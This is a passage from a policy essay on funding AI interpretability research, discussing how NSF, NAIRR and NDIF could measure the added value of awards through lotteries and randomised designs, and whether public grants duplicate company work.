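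Getting a first computer is a much bigger change than getting a few thousand GPU-hours, but the pattern is still useful because the gains were largest where scientists already knew what they wanted to calculate. In interpretability, the equivalent is a researcher who has a method that works on an 8-billion-parameter model and wants to test it on a much larger one. Where the field lacks a good method, more computing is likely to achieve less.

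### How to measure additionality

Funders could learn much more from the programmes they already run, for example by comparing applicants just above and just below the funding line. Their proposals are nearly equal in quality, so later differences are probably due to the award. The Alignment Project funded 60 of its 101 shortlisted teams and could track the other 41 for comparison.

With only 20 teams on each side of the funding line, and paper counts that typically vary by four between teams, an average difference of less than about two and a half papers could easily be chance. The funder would also need to find out where the rejected teams got their money. Boudou and McKeon cite a study of US health research in which winning a grant had only a small effect on publications, apparently because rejected applicants found other funding.

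A lottery among near-equal proposals gives a cleaner comparison, because only chance decides which ones win. In NAIRR's first round, reviewers liked about 50 proposals, but NAIRR had computing time for only 35. It could have accepted the best 20 outright and chosen 15 of the remaining 30 at random. Groups of 15 winners and 15 losers are too small to show much, but NAIRR reviews proposals every month and could combine results from many rounds. In a proposal for an NSF trial, the Institute for Progress (IFP) reports mostly positive feedback from participants in funding lotteries in New Zealand, Germany and Switzerland.

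Staggered access suits a facility that can't admit everyone at once. If NDIF added a trillion-parameter model and 100 groups wanted it, NDIF could pick 50 at random to start in January and admit the rest in July. Six months is long enough to compare which experiments the two halves ran and on which models, but too short to compare their papers.

NDIF's existing service is open to every eligible researcher, so it has no losing applicants. The National Academies' *Experimental Approaches to Improving Research Funding Programs* (2024) describes a suitable design, randomised encouragement. NDIF would pick 100 of 200 eligible groups at random and offer them a training session. Suppose 40% of the invited groups then used the service, compared with 10% of the others, and the invited groups produced an average of 0.15 more studies of large models. The effect on each group that used NDIF because of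 the invitation would be

0.15 ÷ (0.40 − 0.10) = 0.5 studies

This works only if the training helps groups by getting them to use NDIF and in no other way. If a session also taught them better research methods, NDIF would look more useful than it is.

The National Academies workshop also discussed shadow experiments, in which a second group assesses the same proposals without affecting the decision. NSF could run one to test whether NAIRR's general reviewers undervalue interpretability. A panel of specialists would score the same proposals, and NSF could compare the two rankings before deciding whether to reserve any computing.

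All these designs need a good measure of success. Faherty (2026), in *New Science's Report on the NSF*, argues that no widely accepted, rigorous measure of scientific quality exists. Tests with planted behaviours partly solve this problem for interpretability. Funders could give the same test to teams with and without an award, which would be more informative than counting papers.

### NSF's Office of Metascience

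NSF has just created an office that could run such trials. NSF's leaders named the Office of Metascience (metascience is research on how science works) in September 2026, and on 8 October NSF described it as a testbed for studying how researchers respond to new ways of reviewing and funding proposals. NSF had not yet advertised for someone to lead the office. In August, NSF also announced experiments on the design of proposals, the length of awards, review methods and the speed of funding.

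As NSF has described them, these plans concern how it handles grant proposals. They don't mention interpretability or include a test of whether access to computing leads to research that would not otherwise happen. NSF and UKRI have also issued a joint statement on metascience. In its October announcement, NSF describes the statement as an intention to build on principles from the United States' "Kyoto Vision for a Golden Age of Science", and gives no details of a joint trial.

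NSF and UKRI would be good partners for one, since NSF funds NAIRR and UKRI allocates time on AIRR. Britain also has more experience. The UK government reports that its Metascience Unit successfully tested a system in which applicants review one another's proposals, and that it has opened UKRI's award data to outside researchers. If those data include rejected applicants, outsiders could compare teams above and below AIRR's funding line without waiting for a new programme.

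Zhang (2026), in *Researchers Skeptical of NSF Metascience Plan*, reported researchers' doubts about NSF's office soon after the agency set out its plans. Curry (2026), in *Meta Morsels 4*, quotes Berna Devezer of the University of Idaho, who calls a centralised unit "a fundamentally misguided idea" because science is too complex and varied to optimise from the centre. Her objection is a good reason not to let one office redesign all of NSF's grants, but it applies much less to a narrow test, such as whether groups with access to NDIF study larger models than similar groups without it.

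NAIRR's operations centre is the obvious place to start. It could add a lottery for borderline proposals to its plan for measuring success, at little cost beyond that of tracking the teams that lose the lottery.

### Whether public money duplicates company research

Even research that would not have happened without public money may add little if a company has already done something similar. For example, a public grant could pay a university to spend a year building a tool that a company already uses internally. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all study the internals of their own models and have far more computing power than universities. Allen and Taufer note that industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024.

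The risk is greatest for standard tools on small models, such as another set of features for a model that Neuronpedia already covers. Companies also hire from the same small pool of researchers as publicly funded projects. If public money mainly raises salaries, it will fund less new research than the amount spent would suggest.

Some repetition is valuable, however, because companies have an interest in reporting that their models are safe and that their methods work. An outside team that repeats a company's study on an open-weight model can find that the method fails there, a result the company may not have looked for or wanted to publish. Public money pays for few such checks, and the field would benefit from more.

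The overlap also varies between programmes. It is smallest for OMAI's training data and checkpoints, which most companies don't share. NDIF overlaps with companies' internal tools, but those can't replace a public service because outsiders can't use them. The Alignment Project avoids some overlap by funding subjects that companies neglect. AI Forge is hard to judge until DARPA announces its projects.

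Funders will unavoidably duplicate some secret work because they don't know about it. US CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute have agreements or working relationships with leading developers, and could ask them in confidence which interpretability problems they consider solved. NSF and DARPA would still need to treat the answers with caution, because a company could discourage an awkward study by claiming to have already done it.
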